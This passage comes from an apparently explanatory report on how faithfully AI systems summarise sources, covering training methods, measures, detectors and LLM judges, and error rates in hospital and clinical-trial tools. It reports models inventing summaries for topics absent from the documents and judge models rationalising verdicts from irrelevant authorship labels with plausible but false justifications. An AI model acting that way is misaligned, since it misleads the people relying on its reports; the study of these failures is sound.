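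- **Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training in reverse on the marked words. Ordinary training raises the probability p of each word in an example, while this method lowers it by minimising log p.
- **Unlikelihood training** also lowers the probability of the marked words, but by minimising −log(1 − p).
- **Task vector negation** trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second copy's.

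As a baseline, they trained each model on the faithful summaries alone. GPT-4o then rated how consistent the new summaries were with the source, on a scale up to 5. These are the ratings for the chat conversations:

| Model | Faithful examples only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
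| OLMo 2, 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Of the three methods, unlikelihood training worked best on the two smaller models, and task vector negation did slightly better on the two larger ones. Huang and colleagues call unlikelihood training the most effective, but its clearer advantage is that it works across a wide range of weights for the unfaithful examples. It kept improving the models even when those examples carried 70% of the weight in training. Gradient ascent helped only when they carried about 1%, and at higher weights it eventually left the models unable to write coherent text.

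The two formulas suggest why. A model gives each token a raw score, which the software converts into a probability. When a marked word has a probability of 90%, the downward push on its raw score is 0.9 under unlikelihood training and 0.1 under gradient ascent. When the probability has fallen to 1%, the pushes are 0.01 and 0.99. Unlikelihood training therefore acts mainly on errors the model is likely to make, and almost stops once they are suppressed. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on words the model would hardly ever write, so it keeps lowering their scores long after the errors have become rare.

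GPT-4o both marked the errors and rated the results, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy GPT-4o. A separate detector (a model trained to decide whether a source supports a statement) ranked unlikelihood training and task vector negation in the same order for all four models, which reduces this concern. Errors still remained. In one conversation, Robert offers to collect balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. In the baseline summary, Robert provides the address. In the summary after task vector negation, Pam provides it, although she never does so in the conversation.

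Lakara and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase used pairs of summaries instead of marked words. They made a bad version of a good summary by replacing names and other details with false ones and rewriting sentences to include unsupported information. Their training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the good version more likely relative to the bad one. It also compares the model with a frozen copy of the starting model to keep it from drifting too far.

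GPT-4o split the resulting summaries into statements and judged what share of them the source supported. For the smallest model, with half a billion weights, the share was 72% before training, 73% after ordinary training on good summaries, and 77% after preference training on pairs. The benefit shrank as the models grew. With 3 billion weights, the share was 93% after either kind of training. With 7 billion, it was 96% after either kind, up from 95% before training. The experiment gives little reason to expect gains for today's much larger models.

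Training worked best when the bad summaries differed only slightly from the good ones. Adding false details and rewriting a single sentence gave the 77%. Rewriting at least half the summary gave 71%, which was worse than training without any bad examples. Lakara and colleagues suggest that a heavily rewritten summary differs from the good one in style, so the model learns the preferred style instead of the preferred content. Using several bad versions of each good summary did not help either.

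### Position in the source and in the summary

Models may also summarise some parts of a long source less faithfully than others. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) gave models several documents, or one long article divided into sections. A summary can leave out a document without misreporting it, so they had to separate omission from error. They used a detector to compare each summary sentence with every document, then attributed the sentence to the document that supported it best.

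In four of the six collections, most models reported the middle documents less faithfully than the first and last. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 or earlier. One exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did better on the middle documents in a collection with 100 documents per summary.

The middle of a scientific paper also tends to hold the methods and detailed results, which may be harder to summarise. To separate the effect of position from that of content, Wan and colleagues rearranged the documents given to GPT-4o, putting the most important ones at the start, in the middle or at the end. The table gives the faithfulness scores.

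| Collection | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (scientific papers) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents at a time) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Rearranging the documents tests the effect of position directly, and the results show that this effect can be large. With 100 documents, putting the important ones last raised the score by 22 points over putting them first. Wan and colleagues suggest that models rely mainly on the end of very long inputs. The results give less support to the idea that the middle is the worst place. Putting the important documents in the middle gave the lowest score in only two collections and the highest in two others, although those differences were small.

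Telling the model which documents to focus on helped only sometimes. The instruction "focus on the documents in the middle" improved faithfulness to the middle document in two collections, but in PubMed that faithfulness improved more with an instruction to focus on the top documents. More elaborate methods, such as merging separate summaries of each document or updating a running summary one document at a time, did worse than the plain prompt in every collection.

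Some models also become less faithful to the source towards the end of a summary. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked for summaries of up to 30% of the source's length and divided each into fifths. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens, the faithfulness score was 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Scores for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also fell towards the end, but those for Mistral 7B mostly did not.

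Yang and colleagues tested whether the end of any summary tends to be less faithful, perhaps because it deals with minor matters that are easy to get wrong. When they scored summaries that people had written for news articles, faithfulness dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, so the decline in models' summaries does not seem to be built into summarising. The scoring method may exaggerate the decline, though. It compares each atomic claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a concluding sentence that draws on several pieces could score badly even when the source as a whole supports it.

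Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to computing the next. In Llama 3.1, the final sentence of the summary received nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle sentence. In Mistral, the three received similar amounts. They infer that a model departs from the source as it relies more on its own earlier text. Their evidence is a correlation across a few models, and they did not vary the attention given to the summary while holding everything else fixed.

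One of their tests suggests that late errors have a different cause from the Argentina mistake. When they applied an adaptive form of context-aware decoding to Llama 3.1, the score rose in each of the first four fifths but stayed at 0.64 in the last. If stored knowledge caused the late errors, strengthening the source's influence should have reduced them too.

Dividing the source into chunks, summarising each one and merging the results worked better, raising the score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. Wan and colleagues, however, found that merging made summaries less faithful. Length may explain the difference, since most of their summaries ran to about 200 words, while Yang and colleagues asked for well over 1,000. Splitting the work may help with a very long summary, where the end is weakest, but only add another chance for error in a short one. The two studies also used different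 models and measures, so this explanation needs testing.

Lists show a similar decline. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) had five models summarise groups of documents as bullet points, and later points were generally less accurate than earlier ones. The first three were an exception because models often opened with vague introductory statements. Cutting each list to its first five points improved the balance between correct and missing content by at most 2.5 percentage points. This would be a poor remedy for a list of risks, since it could remove a serious one.

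### Requests for content that is not there

A request can presuppose something false. For example, a user might ask for the privacy, bias and misuse risks listed in a model card that doesn't mention any misuse risks. An honest summary would say that the card mentions none. Belem and colleagues tested such requests by asking models to summarise what a set of documents said about a topic that fit the documents' general subject but did not appear in them. The prompt told the models to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant.

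GPT-3.5 wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining about 71% of the time on news articles. Most of these models, all now old, did worse with more documents, perhaps because a larger collection is more likely to contain something that resembles the topic.

These percentages count every failure to decline, including those where the model fabricated nothing. A model might accurately report something from the documents that has nothing to do with the topic. The study's headline figure, that up to 75% of the content in ordinary summaries was hallucinated, also includes more than fabrications, because Belem and colleagues counted any point that matched nothing in a list of expected points. When people inspected a sample of the wrong points in the news summaries, most were off-topic, redundant or too general to be useful. Fabrications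 made up less than 9% of the errors for every model.

The problem persisted in a newer test of question answering. Lee and colleagues gave their six open models passages that lacked the answer to a question and told them to reply "unknown" in such cases. The models did so only 44.1% of the time. The two-comparison version of context-aware decoding raised this to 50.0%, and every model improved somewhat. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may do better.

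The tests directly remove the requested content, so there is little doubt that a request for missing content can lead a model to give an unsupported answer. The reason is less clear. Belem and colleagues mention models' tendency to go along with what users say, but they did not test whether it was the cause. It is sensible for a prompt requesting a list of risks to allow the answer "none", but both tests allowed that answer and the models often still gave unsupported ones.

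### Reading unsupported content from inside a model

If a model's internal computation reflects a conflict with the source, a developer might use that signal to catch errors. The model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it reads. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and classifies the text based on the total.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had Google's open model Gemma 2 read a source followed by a summary. They trained a probe on its activations at the final full stop to decide whether the source supported the last sentence. The model reading the summary did not have to be the one that wrote it, so the method also works on summaries from commercial models whose activations are hidden.

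They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors caught and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. The probe scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two collections of news summaries, and it also stayed accurate when they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other. It did less well on stories whose last sentence contradicts a fact established earlier, for instance when a man described as bald goes for a haircut. It scored 0.75 on these stories with a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma and up to 0.84 with a larger one.

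The news scores probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. A GPT-4.1 model wrote the true and false sentences under different instructions, adding a made-up detail to each false one. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognise which instruction produced a sentence, rather than whether the sentence was true. Made-up details are also extrinsic errors, so the test gives little evidence of how well the probe would detect a changed number or a dropped "may".

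Errors that models make without being told to are harder to detect. Lakara and colleagues trained similar classifiers on the activations and attention weights of small models, and tested them on the news summaries in RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues' corpus of real model errors. The best score was 0.45, and about two thirds of the alarms were false. The gap between these results and those of O'Neill and colleagues is large, but it is not due to the data alone, because the classifiers and models also differed.

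O'Neill and colleagues also shifted a small Gemma model's activations along the direction defined by the probe's weights at the start of each summary. A strong shift towards "unsupported" led to errors in 86% of summaries, as judged by GPT-4.1. A strong shift the other way lowered the rate to 35%, but 84% of those summaries were repetitive.

The researchers conclude that the direction helps cause unsupported content. It clearly affects the output, but what it represents is less certain. When they ran the probe over a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it rated least like unsupported content were full of repeated phrases. The direction may partly distinguish new wording from repeated wording, and a summary that keeps repeating a phrase contains fewer claims that could be false. Developers cannot yet use the direction to make summaries more faithful without making them much worse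 in other ways.

### Changing the wording of the prompt

Most users can change only the prompt, and an instruction to rely on the source has far less influence than the source itself. Lee and colleagues found that, in question answering, replacing the passage changed the probabilities of the words a model wrote about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction to use it. The ratio was about 7 for the choice between the passage's answer and the memorised one. The instruction also mattered more when those two answers differed, so it helps where the source is surprising.

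Other instructions can increase errors. Asking models to avoid inaccuracies, as Peters and Chin-Yee did, made most of them overgeneralise more. Users cannot assume that a sensible instruction works unless somebody has measured its effect on the errors they want to reduce.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, a pilot study, Jaaouine and King (2025) compared seven prompts. Six models summarised the abstracts of eight papers on yeast biotechnology, which gave 336 summaries. The plainest prompt was the word "Summarise" followed by the abstract. Two prompts gave fuller instructions, and the other four repeated one or two sentences of the abstract at the end. The researchers chose the repeated sentences at random or for their similarity to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion".

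They scored each summary on six measures of how closely its words or meaning matched the abstract. The averages were:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| "Summarise" | 0.545 |
| Request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| Request for an abstract with five named sections | 0.576 |
| One key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| One random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
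| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

Repeating random sentences worked better than repeating the key ones, even when the researchers compared the summaries with the key sentences alone. The repetition therefore did not work by directing the models to the key content, but may have led them to copy more of the abstract.

Jaaouine and King take the results as a sign that prompts can affect hallucination. But they did not check whether the abstracts supported the summaries, and comparing wording is a poor substitute for that check. If a summary of the model card copied S3 but changed 14 wrong dosages to 140, it would still share eleven of the sentence's twelve words.

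## How faithfulness is measured

The oldest measures of faithfulness count shared words, and later ones compare sentences, answers to questions or single claims. Developers use these measures to choose between models and to screen summaries, so an error that a measure cannot detect is likely to reach readers.

### Word overlap

ROUGE, a family of scores from 2004, counts the words or short sequences of words that a summary shares with another text. That text is usually a summary written by a person, but it can also be the source. The two basic scores are:

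precision = shared words ÷ words in the summary

recall = shared words ÷ words in the other text

Suppose a summary of the model card reads "it leaks personal data from its training set". All eight words occur in S5 in the same order, so precision against S5 is 100%, whether the score counts single words, pairs or longer sequences. Yet the summary reverses the meaning of S5 because it omits "We found no evidence that". Recall is 62% (8 of 13 words), which doesn't reveal the error because any summary much shorter than its source has low recall.

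A faithful paraphrase scores far lower. "The developer saw no sign of the model revealing private information it was trained on" shares only the words "no" and "it" with S5, so its precision is 13%.

*Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies, reports that ROUGE agrees poorly with human judgements of faithfulness. A later measure, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of words in their context, so it gives "private information" credit for resembling "personal data". BERTScore agrees with human judgements somewhat better, but it can still rate unfaithful summaries too highly.

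### Entailment between sentences

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Early attempts to check summaries this way gave the model the whole document and were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, attributed the failure to the length of the input, because the models had been trained mostly on single sentences. They instead used the model to compare every source sentence with every summary sentence, kept the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, and averaged these values over the summary.

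In their example, a source of four sentences has a summary of three, and the third is wrong:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The average of the highest values is 0.67, and the table shows which sentence lowers it. When the same model read both texts whole, it assigned a 0.91 probability that the summary was entailed.

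Because the score is an average, an unsupported sentence lowers it less in a longer summary. One such sentence lowers the score by about a third here, but could lower it by no more than 0.05 in a summary of 20 sentences. The method also compares each summary sentence with only one source sentence at a time, so a faithful sentence that draws on several could get a low score. For example, "A model trained on English news may underperform in other languages" follows from S1 and S2 together, but neither supports all of it.

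### Questions and answers

Other measures, such as FEQA, use question answering. One model writes questions about the summary, a second answers them twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the software compares the answers. If the answers differ, the summary probably contains an error. For example, entry (e) of the flawed list might produce the question "What does the model reinforce?", and the card contains no answer to it.

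If the questions come from the source instead, they test for omission, because a summary that leaves out the dosage errors contains no answer to a question about them. Laban and colleagues describe a later measure, QuestEval, that combines both sets of questions.

The results depend on which questions the software generates. For entry (a), "On what text does the model underperform?" gets equivalent answers from the list and the card, so it does not reveal the lost "may". A comparison of answers that only matches words will also wrongly treat "7%" and "14 of 200" as different. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate question-answering measures the most effective for factual consistency, but they cite a comparison of 12 measures in which entailment methods were also among the strongest. Question answering needs more computation than entailment, but it gives a person a specific discrepancy to check.

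### Claim precision and coverage

Many current evaluations split the summary into atomic claims and check each one. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, gives the usual formula:

claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

To apply it to the flawed list, a checker must first decide how to split the entries into claims. Entry (b) contains two claims, that the model gives wrong dosages in medical summaries and that it does so in 14% of them. S3 supports the first claim, if the checker overlooks the present tense, but not the second. The checker must also decide whether to count the missing "may" in entry (a) as an error.

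| Unit | Lost "may" forgiven | Lost "may" counted as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Six atomic claims | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Five whole entries | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The same list therefore scores from 0% to 33%. Two published scores are comparable only if the researchers split and judged the claims by the same rules. Scores also depend on what counts as support. The judge in *HalluScan* assesses claims against the supplied text "and general knowledge", so it could pass a true claim that the text doesn't contain.

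Claim precision says nothing about what a summary leaves out, so a separate score is needed:

coverage = important source points reported ÷ all important source points

Suppose S2 to S5 are the card's four important points. The earlier summary made of S1 and S5 then has 100% claim precision but 25% coverage, while a summary made of S2, S3 and S4 has 100% claim precision and 75% coverage. Copying the whole card would score 100% on both measures, so the comparison also needs a length limit.

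Lakara and colleagues averaged a faithfulness score with a completeness score. An average makes models easy to rank, but it gives 80 both to a summary that scores 80 on each and to one that scores 100 for completeness and 60 for faithfulness. Those failures are very different in a list of risks. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a medical note-writing competition that reported the two scores separately. A language model split each note into claims and checked them. On one test set, 0.08% of the best system's claims were hallucinated. That system also had the best coverage among the larger systems, so it had not avoided errors by writing less.

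### Trained detectors and LLM judges

All claim-based scores need a way to decide whether the source supports a claim. One option is a trained detector, such as the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which the AI company Vectara developed and uses to rank language models. Its open version has only 110 million weights. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that HHEM's training data included the training portion of RAGTruth, but that most other details are confidential.

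*MiniCheck* (2024) explains how to train a small detector without much human labelling. Real errors are scarce and expensive to annotate, so the researchers had GPT-4 create difficult examples in two ways:

- **From a claim to a document.** A model splits a claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For a fact about dosage errors, they might be "The model wrote the March summaries" and "The March summaries contained wrong dosages". GPT-4 then writes one document containing both sentences and another that lacks one of them, so that the second no longer supports the claim.
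- **From a document to a claim.** GPT-4 summarises part of a real document in one sentence. The researchers delete the document's sentences one at a time and have a model check which facts in the summary lose their support.

The researchers used these methods to produce 14,000 examples and added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The resulting detector, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 across ten datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost. It learned to combine evidence from several sentences, which the original SummaC method cannot do.

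One test case shows why faithfulness is hard to measure. In a broadcast discussion, one speaker reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems as factors outside their control. Another accepts the excuse about weather but rejects the one about labour. A summary says that airlines blame both and that "experts disagree". Only the first claim is correct, and a checker has to read both speakers' remarks to see that.

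A detector gives each claim a score, and the developer chooses the threshold, often 0.5, above which a claim counts as supported. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more faithful claims.

The alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare the summary with the source. It needs no special training and can explain its verdict, but each check costs more, and the verdict can depend on the wording of the prompt.

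### Testing the tests

Researchers test detectors and judges on summaries that people have already labelled. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of success because most collections are lopsided. In one of those used by Laban and colleagues, 90.6% of the summaries were consistent with their sources, so a detector that accepted everything would be 90.6% accurate and catch no errors. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging two rates:

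balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful summaries accepted + share of unfaithful summaries flagged)

Accepting every summary as faithful now scores 50%, the same as guessing. SummaC's trained version, which uses the whole range of entailment scores rather than only the highest, scored 74.4% across six collections of older summaries.

Counting only the errors a judge catches is just as misleading, because it ignores false alarms. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on chains of reasoning, not summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most planted errors (94.7%), but it also raised false alarms on 29.6% of the unaltered chains, compared with 10.4% for another judge.

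Tamber and colleagues compared detectors and judges on four collections, giving them either whole summaries or separate claims. The table shows average balanced accuracy, using the better prompt for each judge.

| Checker | Whole summaries | Separate claims |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million weights) | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version (355 million) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 73.5% | 71.2% |
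| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 73.0% |

Splitting the summary helped the two smallest detectors but not the larger ones. Small models may handle long summaries poorly, while larger models may benefit from the context that splitting removes. But the judges had different prompts for the two formats, so the wording could explain part of the difference between the formats.

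### Hard cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench* from difficult cases, because a collection full of obvious errors makes every checker look good. They took summaries that ten language models had written of the same passages and ran five popular checkers on them: HHEM, two other detectors, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. A summary counted as challenging if the checkers disagreed about it. They kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, then removed those that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of sport, leaving 75 passages and 750 summaries.

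Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect words in each summary and graded them:

- **Questionable:** people may reasonably disagree about whether it is an error.
- **Benign:** the passage does not support it, but world knowledge or common sense does, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- **Unwanted:** a clear error that is not benign, because it contradicts the passage or adds something neither supported nor true.

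Each summary took the worst grade in it. VeriGray's documents come from this collection.

The checkers did little better than chance. When unwanted and questionable summaries both counted as unfaithful, the highest balanced accuracy was 62.3%, by a method that uses GPT-4o to check each claim separately. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when judging whole summaries with one prompt and 52.2% with another. HHEM's open version scored 52.0%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.1% and 55.2%. For nine of the 13 checkers, more than 70% of mistakes came from accepting a summary that contained an unwanted error.

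The low scores are partly a result of how the cases were selected. When five checkers split three to two, at least two of them are wrong, so some of the five were bound to score poorly on a collection of such cases. But MiniCheck, which was not used to select the cases, did no better. Checkers of that generation probably shared the same weaknesses, and their scores here are probably a poor guide to how often they fail on ordinary summaries. Most of the passages were also short, between about 100 and 400 words.

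### Showing a judge what people marked

A judge model may do better if it can see what annotators considered an error. Tamber and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on FaithBench, built FaithJudge on this idea. Before judging a summary, the model reads the other nine summaries of the same article, with the marked words, the grades and the related source passages.

With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81.3%) and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones (86.7%). The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 84.0%. The best result without examples was 68.8%, also from o3-mini. Adding examples mainly helped the judge catch more errors, but it also slightly raised the false alarm rate. A majority vote among several models did no better than o3-mini alone.

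These figures leave out the benign and questionable summaries. When the researchers counted those as errors too, balanced accuracy was 77.6% with examples and 65.2% without, still a large gain of 12 points (*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, 2025). These results are more relevant for a list of risks, where a true addition is still an error.

FaithJudge only works on articles for which people have already annotated several summaries. A company can use it to compare new models on a fixed set of documents, but not to check a summary of a newly published model card. The annotated summaries given to the judge as examples may also help partly because different models make the same mistakes about the same article. If so, the examples already identify some of the errors the judge has to find.

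### What misleads a judge

A language model that judges summaries has stored knowledge, which can interfere with its comparison of a summary and its source. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding short descriptions to correct news summaries. One version described Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article, and another falsely described it as "a city in America". The judges had to classify 1,336 summaries, split roughly evenly between those with no addition, a true addition and a false addition.

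GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference, and letting it look up facts raised the score only to 0.50. The judges had the most trouble with true additions, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the judges' stored knowledge. The task is harder than checking faithfulness, since the judge must also decide whether the addition is true, and real summaries seldom contain such clumsy insertions. Still, judges could make the same mistake when checking lists of risks. An invented entry such as "reinforces gender stereotypes" is true of many language models, so the stored knowledge that led one model to add it may also lead a judge to accept it.

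A model that judges summaries does not always give the real reason for its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied rationalisation, in which a judge bases its verdict on something irrelevant and then justifies it with plausible claims about the text. They gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content in different words. One summary in each pair was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. After each model chose, the researchers told it that the labels were the wrong way round and asked again.

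The judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, even though the texts had not changed. Having them assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding hardly helped (76–82%). The figure fell to 5–22% when the judge first had to write notes that quoted exact words from the texts, could not alter the notes afterwards, and had to base its scores on them alone.

Some of that improvement probably comes from how the judges handled ties. When there were no labels, the right answer was that the two summaries were equal. Judges using the strict procedure gave that answer in 82–94% of cases, while judges asked for a direct verdict almost never did. Tapwal and colleagues tested preferences between summaries, not the detection of errors, and they report no confidence intervals. Their results still support two easy precautions: hiding the name of the system that wrote a summary,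 and requiring the judge to quote the source before giving a verdict.

### Newer judges

Two studies from 2026 suggest that these problems persist, although neither tested that year's leading commercial models. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate news summaries from 1 to 5. For ratings of consistency with the source, agreement with experts was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

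The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from the judges' internal activations. Agreement on consistency rose to 0.69 for Qwen but fell to 0.56 for Gemma. Qwen's activations therefore contained information missing from its reported score. The same articles appeared in the training and test data, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise particular articles or summarisers.

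Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collected errors that models made without being told to when answering questions from supplied documents. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge detected these errors with an F1 score of 0.69, the best of six methods. Its score was 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters but 0.62 for those over 5,000, and many risk documents are far longer than that.

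They also found two ways in which a test can make a checker look better than it is. One is to use errors that a model was told to make. A detector they trained scored 0.996 on a collection of that kind and at most 0.67 on natural errors. The other is to take the correct answers from a language model, which can agree with the checker because both make the same mistakes. A judge with a few examples in its prompt scored 0.93 against labels from a language model, but 0.69 against labels from people.

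### Human annotation and its limits

Every figure above depends on human labels, which are uncertain. Laban and colleagues list agreement between annotators of 0.53 to 0.80 for four collections, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In FaithBench, after annotators had discussed their differences, agreement was 0.75 on the clear grades and between 0.58 and 0.68 when either middle grade was counted separately. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Chen and colleagues found that individual trained annotators were right about 77% of the time, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

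People may also apply a looser standard than the researchers intend. A summary should count as faithful only if every sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators who give one label to a whole summary accept it when most of its sentences are right. They had five language models score every sentence in four collections, then combined each summary's scores by taking either the lowest, which is the strict rule, or the average. The human labels matched the average better than the lowest score for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

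This could simply mean that the models raised false alarms, which affect the lowest score more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence, or each had flagged at least one. An annotator checked 78 sentences that every model had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. High agreement with human labels like these does not show that a checker is strict, because a checker that misses a single unfaithful sentence may agree with people more often than one that catches it.

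Asking about each claim separately should reduce this bias, but it takes much longer. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110–150 words that contain 26–41 atomic facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130–205 comparisons per biography. Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence to make up for individual mistakes. Few organisations can do this for every summary, so they have people label a sample and use software for the rest.

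Automatic scores are more reliable for comparing systems than for judging a single summary, because some of their errors cancel out over many summaries. In the medical competition, a simple score based on matching keywords ranked the 21 entries in nearly the same order as the LLM judge. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* warns that agreement on individual notes may be weaker, and that both scores ultimately rely on language models. Rankings can still be wrong. Tamber and colleagues compared automatic rankings of ten models with one based on human labels. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge misordered six and Vectara's HHEM ranking misordered 16.

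The share of summaries that a checker flags is not the share that are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 risk statements are unsupported, and that a checker has FaithJudge's success rates on the clear cases in FaithBench. It would catch 41 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 126 of the other 950. The flagged share would be 17%, more than three times the true error rate of 5%. If the checker's success rates on similar documents are known, a simple correction recovers the true figure:

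true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of errors caught − false alarm rate)

Here that is (16.7% − 13.3%) ÷ (81.3% − 13.3%), or 5%.

The same checker would be useful for screening. A person would review 167 statements instead of 1,000, and about a quarter of those would be wrong. The 833 that passed would have an error rate of about 1%, compared with 5% across all 1,000. Running the checker again would not find the nine remaining errors, because they are ones it cannot detect.

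## How often current systems misreport their sources

Published error rates for recent AI summaries range from 1.5% to 95%. The systems differ less than this range implies, because some researchers counted wrong sentences while others counted summaries with at least one error, and the sources included news articles, hospital records and videos. The largest studies also relied on automatic checkers, which make mistakes too.

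### Hospital records

Epic, which makes software for patient records, offers hospitals a tool called IP Insights that summarises a patient's notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it on 706 summaries across a seven-hospital health system, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the figures from their preprint. The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into atomic claims. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its verdicts with those of physicians on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations.

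The average summary contained about 60 claims, so the detector flagged about seven per summary. At this rate, summaries without errors are probably rare, though readers could take the headline's "twelve percent of time" to mean that 88% of summaries have none.

The detector disagreed with the physicians on nine of the 295 claims both judged. If it is wrong equally often elsewhere, the true rate is between about 9% (if all its mistakes are false alarms) and 15% (if all are missed errors). This estimate is based on only five summaries, so the real uncertainty is larger. Yesil Science also calls the flagged claims "fabricated", although the overall rate counts invented and distorted claims together.

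On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Many notes repeat one another or concern minor matters, so this figure does not measure how much important information the tool left out. Still, a summary can be faithful to the notes the tool used and miss a later note that corrects them.

The researchers also used the tool to regenerate 385 summaries. Only 37.9% of the new versions had the same meaning as the originals, so a doctor who has checked one version cannot assume the next will be right. In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians said they were comfortable relying on the output with little verification. That is a high figure for a tool with seven flagged claims per summary, though Yesil Science presents it as a sign of distrust.

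### Clinical trials

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested shorter summaries of a more orderly source. The study used 200 completed trials on cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial in 150–200 words for healthcare providers, for patients, and for the insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment. The prompts told the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of filling it in.

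This produced 1,800 summaries, and one annotator compared 51 of them with their records. The annotator scored each on six dimensions, with 3 for full faithfulness, 2 for a minor problem and 1 for a clear violation. Four of the averages were:

| Dimension | Average score |
|---|---|
| No unsupported claims | 1.55 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.29 |
| No selective reporting | 2.71 |
| Statistical integrity | 2.73 |

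An average of 1.55 means that at least 23 of the 51 summaries (45%), and possibly as many as 37, received the lowest score for unsupported claims. The instruction to add nothing was not enough to prevent unsupported claims. The three models had similar results. Summaries for patients did slightly worse on this dimension, which Williams had expected because plain language requires more paraphrasing and inference.

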